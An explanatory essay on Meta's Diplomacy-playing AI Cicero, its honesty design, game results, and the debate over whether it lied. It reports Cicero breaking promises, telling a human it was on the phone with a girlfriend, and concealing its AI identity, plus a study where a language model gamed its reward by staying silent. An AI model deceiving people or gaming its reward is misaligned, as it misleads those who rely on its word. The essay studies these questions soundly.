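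The label therefore describes what the message implies, even if the sender was lying. On 194 messages that researchers labelled by hand, the inferred plans contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. Because the label matches the words, the language model can learn even from a liar's message. When Cicero later supplies its real plan, the same training should lead the model to produce a true statement.

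Bakhtin and colleagues write that this design maximises both honesty and the ability to coordinate. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Adam Lerer, who worked on Cicero, as saying that the team abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would damage later cooperation.

Andrew Goff, a champion Diplomacy player on the team, says in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that Cicero learned, as the best human players do, that lying is a poor strategy. Cicero can't have learned this from self-play, which had no messages and so gave it no experience of the consequences of lying. Goff also says that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie, which is more plausible and would explain why the researchers built it to be honest.

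### What the honesty rule allows

The rule applies to Cicero's plan at the moment it writes a message. If another player then makes a better offer, Cicero can change its move and doesn't have to tell the first player. Mike Lewis, another of the researchers, said in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* that Cicero is "designed to never intentionally backstab" but sometimes changes its mind.

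A promise influences the final move somewhat because it changes the anchor policy. Suppose that after Cicero promises to retreat, the clone considers a retreat 99 times as likely as an attack. The bonus for retreating is 0.003 × ln 99, or about 0.014. Cicero will therefore attack if that would raise its expected share of the score by more than about 1.4 percentage points. It doesn't separately estimate how much trust it would lose by breaking the promise. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considers dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and doesn't model how dialogue affects long-term relationships.

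Brown wrote in the Reddit session that Cicero may also withhold details of its plans from a player it is about to attack. The third filter encourages this by removing messages that would help the recipient defend. According to Goff, Cicero would usually answer honestly if asked directly about its plans, but it learned not to volunteer them.

Cicero's setup for fast games was another source of inconsistency. To keep up with the conversation, Cicero used separate machines to handle the messages to each player and another machine to update its orders. It could therefore send England a message before taking account of what Germany had just written.

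Some messages also break the rule, because the language model sometimes contradicts Cicero's plan and the filters don't catch every case. This may be most common when Cicero plans an attack, because people rarely announce attacks to their targets, so the model has few honest examples to imitate. *AI Deception* (2023) argued that Cicero had broken promises and lied despite its designers' efforts to make it honest.

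### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 anonymous games in a league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games without a winner ended after the game year 1908. Cicero faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%. This comparison exaggerates its lead because the seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so a higher score for Cicero meant a lower average for the other six players. Cicero scored about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

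Cicero ranked fourth among the 46 participants who had played more than one game and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league, which had 21 participants.

These are strong results, but the human averages came from far fewer games than Cicero's. Two of the three people who ranked above Cicero in the group of 46 had played four games or fewer, and the third averaged 35.1% over 11 games. The league included newcomers as well as experienced players, so the results don't show that Cicero could beat a table of experts.

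The website tells users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players, but the researchers did not tell Cicero's opponents that they were playing against an AI in these games. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known bot differently. In their earlier no-press experiments, several players had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it.

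After the study, the researchers told all the participants about the AI and asked permission to publish their conversations. No message sent during a game suggested that anyone had recognised Cicero as an AI, though one player voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts in a chat afterwards. The five-minute limit on turns probably helped Cicero avoid detection, because people write longer messages and have more time to question a mistake when turns last 24 hours. The team had originally planned to use games with 24-hour turns, but these took too long to play.

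### Which parts made the difference?

The researchers tested only the complete system in games against people. One of them, Emily Dinan, explained in the Reddit session that a silent version, or one without intents, would probably have frustrated the players and been recognised as a bot.

The researchers tested such versions in simulation instead, with 280 games for each pairing. One copy of each version played against six imitation agents, which mimicked human moves and messages. Some versions also played against six copies of Cicero.

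| Lone agent | Score among six imitation agents | Score among six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Without nonsense filters | 35.8% | – |
| Sending no messages | 13.7% | – |
| Sending no messages and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Value network trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |

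Cicero did much worse in both columns with a value network trained only on human games, so self-play clearly improved its judgement of positions. But none of these versions removed the penalty, so the table doesn't show how much staying near human play contributed.

The results for conversation are harder to interpret. Removing the intents and filters, which had made the messages more accurate, did not lower the score. Sending more messages raised it enormously, but only among the imitation agents. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that in human games, players who exchange many friendly messages also tend to cooperate. The imitators learned this pattern and became friendly towards anyone who wrote to them often, whatever the messages said. As with the 2017 negotiators, a simulated human had a weakness that real people may not share. (The version that played against people used the more talkative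 setting.)

The games with people provide some evidence that conversation improved coordination. The researchers counted support orders to or from Cicero in which the supported unit made the move. They calculated what the count would have been if Cicero had kept the orders it planned before each turn's conversation, or if Diplodocus-High had chosen the orders.

| Source of the orders | Coordinated support moves per game | Support orders that changed the outcome, per game |
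|---|---|---|
| Human players | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Cicero, after conversation | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Cicero, before conversation | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Conversation increased the number of coordinated moves by about a quarter, though the comparison somewhat favours Cicero's final orders. The other players had chosen their moves after talking to Cicero, so orders that ignored those conversations were bound to fit those moves less well. Even with that advantage, Cicero coordinated less often than the people it outscored. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) later examined this gap in new games with people.

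## Did Cicero keep its word and cooperate with people?

Cicero broke some of its promises and told some outright falsehoods, but in later games it seems to have broken its word no more often than the people it played against. It was less persuasive than they were, and people found it harder to plan with Cicero than with each other. It is still uncertain whether Cicero ever made a promise it was already planning to break.

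### The charge

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and three colleagues disputed this a year later in *AI Deception*, after reading transcripts of Cicero's games. They accused Cicero of planning deception in advance, breaking agreements and telling "bald-faced lies". Bakhtin and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, but they didn't discuss the cases that Park and colleagues found.

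Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals of its own, so a record of its behaviour is enough evidence. But they also accuse Cicero of premeditation, claiming that it made a commitment it "never intended to keep". Supporting that claim requires evidence of what Cicero was planning at the time. Cicero computes its planned moves, or intent, before it writes each message, so whether it planned to keep the commitment should have a definite answer. However, Park and colleagues present only the messages, without the intents behind them.

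### France, Germany and England

In the main example, Cicero plays France against people. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *we need to talk about cicero*, goes through the exchange in order:

1. Cicero asks Germany which of them should advance into the North Sea, and the two settle on an invasion.
2. Cicero tells England that it will support England if anyone attacks there.
3. Cicero tells Germany to move in, and mentions that England thinks it has Cicero's support.

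Cicero went on to win the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it planned the attack with Germany before it promised England anything. But Cicero recalculates its intent every time it sends or receives a message, so it could have changed its mind twice, planning to attack when it wrote to Germany, to defend England when it wrote to England, and then to attack again. The LessWrong essay accepts that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception, since England is misled just as badly.

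Changing plans twice in a few minutes would be less strange in Cicero than in a person, because each conversation shifts the anchor policy and, slightly, Cicero's choice of moves. The promise could also have come from an outdated plan, a known risk in fast games, or from a language error that the filters missed.

The third message reveals little about what Cicero was planning earlier, although it looks like a confession. An intent contains only moves, not England's beliefs. But when the language model wrote to Germany, its input included Cicero's conversation with England, so it could report that England expected support whether or not Cicero had set out to create that expectation. By then, however, Cicero was exploiting a false belief that its own message had caused.

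Whether Cicero lied to England depends largely on what it was planning when it sent the message. If it was planning to support England, the promise was true when made and Cicero changed its plan later. If it was already planning the attack, the promise was false from the start, though the cause might have been a language error. Cicero comes closest to choosing a lie because it works when it filters out drafts likely to hurt its expected score, since that filter could have discarded an honest draft and kept a misleading one.

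### Two broken agreements and an invented girlfriend

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of units, but soon afterward suggested to Germany that they attack England. Because the promise came first, a later change of plan explains the messages well. The LessWrong essay cites a commenter who doubts that such a message is a promise, because the language model may only be repeating what winning players tend to write in that position. The model may have learned the phrase that way, but the person who receives it will still read it as a promise.

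In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia's human player asked why, Cicero replied, "I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab me." The exchange doesn't show when Cicero decided to break the agreement. Its explanation is unreliable because intents contain no reasons, which Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge limited their control over how Cicero explained its actions. The language model may have made up a plausible excuse. The excuse could also be roughly right, because Cicero estimates whether other players would gain by attacking it, but Park and colleagues don't report what it predicted Russia would do.

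Cicero's clearest falsehood was telling a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, when the player asked where it had been during a ten-minute infrastructure failure. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have helped by making Cicero seem human. But Cicero's planning deals only with moves, so the claim almost certainly came from the language model alone. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the model tended to invent details about its personal life because people often mention theirs in the training games. They reduced this by blocking about 100 words and phrases, but couldn't anticipate every excuse.

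### The defence that Cicero changed its mind

Meta's best-known answer to complaints of betrayal is Mike Lewis's comment that Cicero sometimes changes its mind, which he made before *AI Deception* appeared. A change of mind would explain the two broken agreements. It would explain the North Sea case only if Cicero changed its mind twice, and it wouldn't explain Cicero's claim to have a girlfriend.

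The LessWrong essay contains a better objection to the defence than the one about the timing of the messages. In its example, one person agrees to share a flat after already signing for a different one, while another agrees sincerely and then gets a job in another town. Only the first person lied, but we would still expect the second to tell the prospective flatmate promptly, so that they could make other arrangements. Cicero has no procedure for telling people that its plans have changed, and its filters may even make it less likely to do so. The defence is therefore a better answer to the charge that Cicero lied than to the charge that it left people misled.

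Park and colleagues, for their part, call Cicero's betrayals systematic without counting how many promises it made or kept. They also don't compare it with the people in the same games. (They cite its training on a "truthful" subset of the data as well, but only the model that labelled messages with intents used that subset.)

### Twenty-four new games

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports counts from 24 new games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. The researchers recruited players from online Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. A game usually lasted fourteen turns, with ten minutes of negotiation in each. Unlike the people in Meta's league, these players knew they were playing with a bot.

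Before each negotiation, the players entered their planned moves. They labelled every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, marked incoming messages they thought were lies, and guessed which powers were bots. The games produced 27,665 messages, of which Cicero sent 20,270.

Cicero was clearly the stronger player, winning 20 of the 24 games. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. With each of the seven powers, Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than people did, from 4.1 against 3.9 with Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 with Austria.

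### Comparing words with moves

To check promises automatically, the researchers trained a program to translate messages into abstract meaning representation, a structured notation that records who intends to do what. They could then compare a move *m* in a message with the orders *I* that a player had planned before the negotiation and the orders *F* that the player finally gave:

- A player breaks a commitment by promising *m* when $m \notin F$.
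- A player persuades another by suggesting *m* when the other's orders satisfy $m \notin I$ and $m \in F$.

Suppose Germany plans to move a fleet to the North Sea, and England suggests Sweden instead. If Germany goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees but attacks Norway, it has broken a commitment. This also counts as a broken commitment if Germany meant what it said but later had to defend Denmark, so counting broken commitments can't distinguish lies from changes of mind.

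| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments, share of messages | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, but it sent nearly twice as many messages per seat, about 205 compared with 107. The number of broken commitments per seat was therefore almost the same, at 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people.

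The program also made many mistakes. In a sample of 4,792 messages, it found 20 of the 28 broken commitments that experts identified, but wrongly flagged 19 other messages, about 0.4% of the rest. If that rate held in all the games, false alarms would account for about 80 of the 130 broken commitments it attributed to Cicero and about 30 of the 98 it attributed to people. Cicero would then have broken roughly half as many commitments per seat as people did. This estimate rests on only 19 errors, and the program recognises only promises about particular moves, so it misses a player who agrees to an alliance and then betrays it.

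### How often people lie, and how often others notice

The usual human baseline comes from twelve games between people that Denis Peskov and colleagues published in 2020, in which players labelled their own lies. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts 842 lies in the 17,289 messages, or 4.9%. Based on a keyword sort, about a third of the lies concern moves, such as a promise of support. Another 27 are false excuses, so Cicero's imaginary phone call has some human precedent.

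In the 24 games with Cicero, people labelled 4.3% of their messages as lies. They sent 273 of these lies to Cicero and 45 to other people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports the rates as 3.7% and 0.6%, but it divides both counts by all the messages people sent. About 5.3% of the messages people sent to Cicero were lies, compared with about 2.0% of those they sent to each other, so people lied to Cicero at more than twice the rate.

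People were poor at noticing lies. Senders labelled 45 of their messages to other people as lies, and the recipients suspected only five of these. The recipients suspected 162 messages from other people in total, so about 3% of their suspicions were correct.

Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. This isn't good evidence that Cicero lied more. Cicero didn't label its own messages, so nobody could check suspicions about it the way they could for people, and the count of broken commitments suggests it lied less. Players may have distrusted Cicero because they suspected it was a bot, or they may have mistaken its contradictions for lies.

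Human players changed their minds too. Experts reviewed 1,611 messages that people had sent in four of the games and judged 16 to be deceptive, but the senders had labelled only three of those as lies. In one, France assured Germany that it would keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved to Burgundy. If the labels are sincere, people often mean a promise and break it later, much as Lewis said Cicero does. (The experts also disagreed with 72 of the 75 messages that senders had called lies, perhaps because nothing in the moves gave them away.)

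### Strategy or cooperation?

The researchers conclude that Cicero wins more through strategy than through communication. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), an article from the university where some of them work, gives the same account.

The paper's best evidence is that people persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them, 21.1% to 10.9%. People and Cicero each made suggestions in roughly 8% of their messages. But the players knew there was a bot in the game and may have discounted suggestions from anyone they suspected of being the bot. The measure also doesn't count a suggestion as successful if it matches what the other player had already planned, even if it helps the two coordinate.

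Cicero was also harder to persuade than people were. It adopted 8.6% of the moves people suggested to it, while people adopted 21.1% of each other's suggestions. That could reflect stubbornness or better judgement, because a stronger player has less reason to follow advice.

In a separate experiment, copies of Cicero played 180 games against each other. Three copies in each game could send messages, and the other four were silent. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages taken from old human games. Copies that sent only messages about moves did best, but they gained an average of 0.2 more supply centres than those that sent random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

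The content of Cicero's messages therefore seems to matter little when its partners are copies of itself. Exchanging messages may still matter, since a Cicero that could not do so did worse than average among ordinary copies in Meta's simulations. Neither experiment shows how much conversation matters in games with people. The researchers proposed 5 to 10 more games in which Cicero could send people only information about moves, which would test this more directly.

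The players' own impressions somewhat support the conclusion. In 42 survey responses, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, while 17% agreed that the AI players did. About 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for other players in general.

The researchers also report that people could reliably recognise Cicero, and that those who had played it before were better at it than newcomers. They measured this with an F-score, which combines the share of bots a player found with the share of guesses that were right. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end, and newcomers reached 0.77.

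These scores are less impressive than they look, because a typical player faced about four copies of Cicero and two people. Calling everyone a bot would find all four copies and be right two-thirds of the time, for an F-score of about 0.8 if the researchers used the standard formula. Returning players may have learned to recognise Cicero's style, or just that most of their opponents were bots. Still, Cicero's success at passing for human in Meta's league depended partly on players not looking for a bot.

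"Less cooperation" in the paper's title is slightly misleading, because the researchers treat Cicero's lower rate of deception as a weakness in communication. Skilled deception may help a Diplomacy player win, but a player who breaks fewer promises is in one sense more cooperative. The evidence that Cicero cooperated less comes from the persuasion rates, the survey, and Meta's own finding that it coordinated fewer support moves than people did.

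### Using Cicero to spot deceptive offers

If Cicero's strength is strategy, it may be more useful for judging what other people propose. Wongkamjan and colleagues use its value network to detect offers that are too good to be true. Suppose player *j* proposes a deal to player *i*. The moves in the deal are $\hat a_i$ and $\hat a_j$, the moves they would otherwise make are $a_i$ and $a_j$, and *u* is a player's expected score. They calculate three quantities:

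$$\text{bait}=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(a_i,\hat a_j)$$

$$\text{switch}=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(\hat a_i,a_j)$$

$$\text{edge}=u_j(\hat a_i,a_j)-u_j(a_i,a_j)$$

The bait is what the recipient gains by following a deal that the proposer honours. The switch is what the recipient loses if the proposer breaks the deal, and the edge is what the proposer gains by deceiving the recipient.

In an invented example, Austria offers Italy a deal. Italy expects a score of 20% if both keep it, 16% if only Austria does, and 9% if only Italy does. The bait is the 4 points Italy gains by keeping the deal when Austria does too, which gives Italy a good reason to accept. The switch is the 11 points Italy loses if it keeps the deal and Austria doesn't. Austria expects 22% if only Italy keeps the deal and 17% if neither does, so the edge is 5 points, which gives Austria a good reason to cheat.

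The researchers trained a small network to combine these values with the wording of the message. They tested it on 1,000 messages from Peskov's games, 80 of which were lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, but 41 of those contained no proposal that the program could translate into moves. Llama 3.1, a general language model, flagged 45.5% of the messages when asked to judge them directly, and fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies.

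In Meta's much larger collection of games, which includes messages from people and Cicero, the detector flagged 1.4% of the sampled messages. Reviewers compared the promises in the flagged messages with the senders' final orders and confirmed 73% of the flags. They could not see whether a sender had changed plans in between, so this check has the same limitation as the earlier count of broken commitments.

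Wongkamjan and colleagues want the detector to warn players before they accept a suspicious offer, but they haven't tested it in live games. A detector whose warnings are usually right could help even if it misses three lies out of four. In this use, Cicero would be an adviser, so its difficulty in persuading people would matter less.

In the detector's one false alarm in the first test, Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move and kept its word, though it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia.

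### Does lying break a norm?

Diplomacy's rules make agreements non-binding, so Cicero broke no rule by breaking a promise. The LessWrong essay argues that lying in a game that rewards it is "at worst banal", and that treating all deception as equally bad encourages developers to explain it away. It also infers from Cicero's frequent wins that its mixture of honesty and deception must be close to the best one, but an agent with superior tactics can win despite lying too often, too rarely or at the wrong moments.

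What the rules allow also differs from what players find acceptable. The people in Peskov's games labeled about 5% of their own messages as lies. Much of this honesty may be prudence, since a player known for lying will struggle to find allies. Kramár and colleagues' learned deviators had no norms, yet they also kept nearly all their contracts.

The best evidence of a norm is about when to betray an ally. The LessWrong essay quotes Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, who said that "top level players pick their moments to be ruthless". On this view, good players betray an ally to win the game, but not for a trivial gain. The person playing Russia seems to have expected something similar. After Cicero's attack, this player asked why and then called Cicero "obviously a threat to everyone".

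Both reactions could also be strategic. Betraying an ally for a small gain wastes trust that might be worth more later, and calling a player a threat may turn the others against them. As with revenge, a better test would be whether people still hold back on the last turn.

People's greater willingness to lie to Cicero is similarly ambiguous. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* suggests that people believed Cicero doesn't hold grudges. If so, fear of retaliation was part of what kept them honest with each other. They may also have felt that they owed a machine less honesty than a person.

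Diplomacy allows players to lie about their moves, but that doesn't obviously make it acceptable to lie about who is playing. Someone who accepts that an ally may attack next year hasn't necessarily agreed to negotiate with a program that claims to have a girlfriend. However, the researchers, not Cicero, decided to conceal that it was an AI.

Cicero has no rule against betraying an ally for a trivial gain. In the earlier example, it broke its promise to retreat for a gain of about a tenth of an equal share. It also ignores how a betrayal affects later trust, so it has no moral or prudent reason to be patient.

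## Is staying close to human behaviour the same as following a norm?

Staying close to human behaviour is not the same as following a norm, although the two often lead to the same actions. A penalty for departing from human play discourages an agent from breaking promises if people rarely break them, but the agent will still break one when it stands to gain enough. The penalty also preserves human habits that have nothing to do with norms, and it is least reliable in situations that the records of human play don't cover.

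### What following a norm involves

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes norms in terms of preferences and expectations, which makes her account easy to apply to games. In her view, people prefer to follow a norm only under certain conditions. *Norms in the Wild*, a review of one of her books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that these conditions concern empirical expectations, which are about what other people do, and normative expectations, which are about what other people think one ought to do.

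Suppose France and Germany agree to leave their border undefended. Each would score most by attacking while the other keeps the agreement. But a player who follows a norm of keeping agreements would rather keep this one, provided they expect the other player to keep it and to think that both of them should. Bicchieri argues that this is how norms turn mixed-motive games into coordination games. A player who expects to be attacked goes back to maximising their own score.

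The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that people's behaviour matches their beliefs about what is right only if they have this conditional preference and also expect others to conform, so approving of a norm is not enough to make people follow it.

An agent's behaviour can show whether it has anything like this preference, even if nobody can say whether it has beliefs. Three questions help to distinguish an agent that follows a norm from one that imitates people who do:

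- Does it comply when a breach pays? The breach has to pay even after any retaliation, because the threat of retaliation can be enough to make an agent comply. Kramár and colleagues' learned deviators kept more than 99% of their contracts for that reason.
- Does it comply in situations absent from its data? The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes norms as standards that reach beyond the situation at hand. Someone who thinks that promises bind doesn't need to have seen anyone keep one in the same position.
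- Does it respond to other players' breaches as people do? Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025), in *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, write that from an early age people enforce the norms of their communities as well as adopting them.

### The price of a breach

Suppose people break a certain kind of promise 1% of the time, and breaking it would raise a penalised agent's expected score by *g*. Under the piKL formula, the odds that the agent breaks it are

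$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\,e^{g/\lambda}$$

Breaking the promise becomes as likely as keeping it when *g* = λ ln 99, or about 4.6λ. The table gives this gain for four values of λ, on a scale where a full win is worth 1.

| λ | Where the agents used it | Gain that makes a breach as likely as compliance | Chance of a breach that gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Some of Diplodocus's practice games | 0.46 | 1.6% |
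| 0.01 | Some of Diplodocus-High's practice games | 0.046 | 60% |
| 0.003 | Cicero's own moves | 0.014 | Practically 100% |
| 0.0001 | Diplodocus's own moves after the first turn | 0.0005 | Practically 100% |

With λ at 0.1, breaking a promise has to gain the agent almost half a win before it is as likely to break the promise as keep it. Few single moves in Diplomacy are worth that much, so this agent would nearly always keep its promise. With λ at 0.0001, the agent reaches the same even odds when the gain is only about 1/2,000 of a win.

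The penalty for breaking the promise grows slowly as human breaches become rarer. If people broke the promise once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100, the penalty would only double, to about 9.2λ.

The penalty also depends only on how rarely people make a move, not on why they avoid it. It is the same for a brilliant move that people overlook as for an equally rare betrayal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced players usually avoid. It often abandoned areas that people would consider vital to push into others that were easier to defend. Zijlstra, a player who learned from its games, still doesn't use its full opening for Germany because it means "going all in on that alliance". This opening was rare among people because it relied so heavily on an ally. A λ large enough to prevent rare betrayals would also have discouraged this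 commitment to an ally.

Raising λ further would not remove all betrayals, because the anchor policy includes the ones people commit. An agent that copied people perfectly would still break this promise 1% of the time.

### A prior that reward can overrule

The same mathematics applies to language models, which developers often train with a KL penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever output earns the most reward. In practice, training without the penalty makes a model's text less varied and more repetitive. With the penalty, the best policy π\* is again the anchor policy τ times $e^{r/\lambda}$, where *r* is the reward, divided by a number *Z* that makes the probabilities add up to 1.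 This has the form of Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. The anchor policy τ acts as the prior belief and the reward acts as the evidence, which counts for more when λ is small.

One can also rewrite the quantity that training maximises as

$$\lambda \ln Z-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\parallel\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so maximising penalised reward means getting as close as possible to π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result.

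If the prior probability of a betrayal is 1%, the betrayal gains 0.01 and λ is 0.003, the reward multiplies the odds by about 28 and the probability rises to 22%. Human reluctance to betray lowers the probability, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise argues that the reward dominates a language model's training unless the penalty is strong enough to keep the update modest. It adds that in practice, an explicit penalty often achieves little more than stopping the training early would.

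Korbak and colleagues contrast this with an absolute rule, such as a ban on swearing. The designer sets the probability of every output that contains a swear word to zero and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, so no reward can make the model swear. Cicero had such rules against insults but not against betrayals, which are harder to define because a friendly message or an unrequested support order may imply a promise without stating one. A total ban on betrayal would also be stricter than the human norm, since Diplomacy players accept some betrayals.

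### Situations the data doesn't cover

In an unfamiliar position, the anchor policy is only a guess at what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can therefore stay close to a model of people while behaving in ways those people never would.

Suppose people never commit a certain betrayal, but a clone trained on a limited number of their games gives it a probability of 1%. The clone is a good model of people by the usual measure, since their divergence from it is only 0.01. An agent that commits the betrayal 1% of the time has zero divergence from the clone, but its divergence from people is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do.

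Cohen and colleagues show that even an ideal imitator has this problem. Their imitator considers every explanation of the data that a computer program could express, and gives more weight to shorter programs. Two of these explanations fit the data equally well. One is that people will go on behaving as they have. The other is that they will do so until some event that has never happened, and then start maximising the agent's reward.

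The second program is longer, so it starts with less weight, but the imitator can't rule it out until the event occurs. If the second program needs 10 extra bits, it keeps at least 1/1,024 of the simpler program's weight. An agent that follows the second program after the event then has a total divergence of at most about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,024, however long it continues. More data helps only because simple events that have never happened become rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

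They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. A trained agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and the original model wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty for diverging from the original model, but it was either too weak once the agent found a high-reward strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing. They therefore capped the agent's total divergence at 10 or 20 for the whole conversation.

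With divergence from the original model capped at 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the reward program scored each empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum. The first few silences used up most of the permitted divergence. After that, more silence was likely under the original model too, so continuing added very little divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it chose the original model's teaching as better 88.7% of the time.

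With the divergence capped at 10, the agent was less consistently silent, but GPT-3.5 still chose the original model over it 84.7% of the time. A divergence of 10 corresponds to a frequency of one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore a student in even that share of real conversations.

The theory concerns an idealised imitator, and the experiment confirms only parts of it. Diplomacy also differs from the setting studied. Diplodocus faces the penalty separately on every turn, so repetition alone probably doesn't lower the penalty for strange behaviour. Cicero may be more vulnerable because its anchor policy also depends on conversations, and a single invented message could mislead it.

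Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious anchor policy, which considers several plausible models of people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models put the chance of a betrayal at 2%, 1% and zero, the policy uses zero, so the penalty for betrayal is infinite. The resulting probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute this policy efficiently. In Diplomacy it would also permit many betrayals, because people commit them and every plausible model would give them some probability.

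### Responding to other players' breaches

The penalty affects retaliation much as it affects promises. Suppose people retaliate after a certain kind of betrayal 90% of the time, although doing so reduces their expected score. An agent is equally likely to retaliate or not when that reduction is λ ln 9, or about 2.2λ. This is 0.22 when λ is 0.1, but only 0.007 at Cicero's setting and 0.0002 at Diplodocus's.

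Diplodocus would therefore rarely take revenge that worsened its own position. It can still predict revenge by other players, since it models some of them with λ at 0.1. In effect, it tries to avoid being punished without taking on any duty to punish others. This may help its score, but in a group made up entirely of such agents, little beyond ordinary self-interest would deter betrayal.

A fixed anchor policy also can't follow a change in a community's standards. On Bicchieri's account, people may stop following a norm when they see that others no longer follow it or no longer think people should. The agent may respond to an individual who has just attacked it, if people in the records did so in similar positions. But if players everywhere became stricter about promises, the agent would keep its old anchor policy until someone trained a new one.

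### Do people pass these tests?

One could object that people also weigh norms against gains. Responders in the ultimatum game reject unfair offers less often when there is more money to divide, and Diplomacy players labelled about 5% of their messages as lies. In Bicchieri's own account, people follow norms only conditionally. It would be unreasonable to require an agent to keep every promise, no matter what it loses by doing so, when people don't.

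A partner may not need an agent to have the right motives. When France decides whether to leave its border with Germany undefended, it needs to know how likely Germany is to attack. If Germany attacks as rarely as a trustworthy person would, it matters little to France whether Germany cares about promises.

This objection succeeds against a demand for unconditional compliance, but people and penalised agents weigh breaches differently. People consider the harm a breach does and what is at stake, which is why good Diplomacy players may betray an ally to win the game but not for a trivial gain. The penalty is the same for two equally rare breaches, even if one ruins an ally and the other does almost no harm.

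To predict the agent's conduct, France also needs to know what the agent would do when it could gain by departing from human play. If λ is small, France would be mistaken to expect human restraint from Germany just because Germany has made ordinary human moves for several years. The agent may have made those moves because they were also the best ones, and it will abandon the human pattern as soon as a better move appears.

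### Other ways to train an agent

Some training methods aim to make agents compatible with people without using human data. In one of them, other-play, an agent practises with a copy of itself, with the game's interchangeable parts relabelled at random for the copy. Suppose two players have to choose the same one of ten levers without talking. A match on any of nine levers scores 1 point, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9. Separate runs of ordinary self-play will usually settle on different levers among the nine. In other-play, the nine are indistinguishable, so an agent that picks one of them matches its partner only one time in nine. Agents from separate runs therefore all learn to choose the tenth lever.

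Fictitious co-play uses a variety of training partners instead. Researchers train several self-play agents separately and keep early versions of each one as less skilled partners. They then train a new agent to do well with all of them, so it can't rely on the habits of any one partner.

Both methods address the problem that two separately trained DORAs had with each other, but an agent can't learn from either one which convention people use. If France and Italy were interchangeable in the Munich example, other-play would rule out both the convention that France attacks and the convention that Italy does. The players would have to choose at random, and their orders would match at most half the time. Because researchers developed both methods for cooperative games, neither method gives an agent a reason to be fair when its interests conflict with a partner's.

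Practice partners that punish breaches do give an agent a reason to keep its word. If a partner notices a breach with probability *q* and the agent then loses *s*, a breach is worthwhile only when it gains the agent more than *q* × *s*. With a 50% chance of losing 0.10, for example, the breach must gain more than 0.05. Reputation can have a similar effect, and *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) cites evidence that it makes language-model agents less likely to overuse a shared resource. But such an agent will still break its word when it can escape punishment, and it will learn the wrong expected penalty if its practice partners punish more or less than people do.

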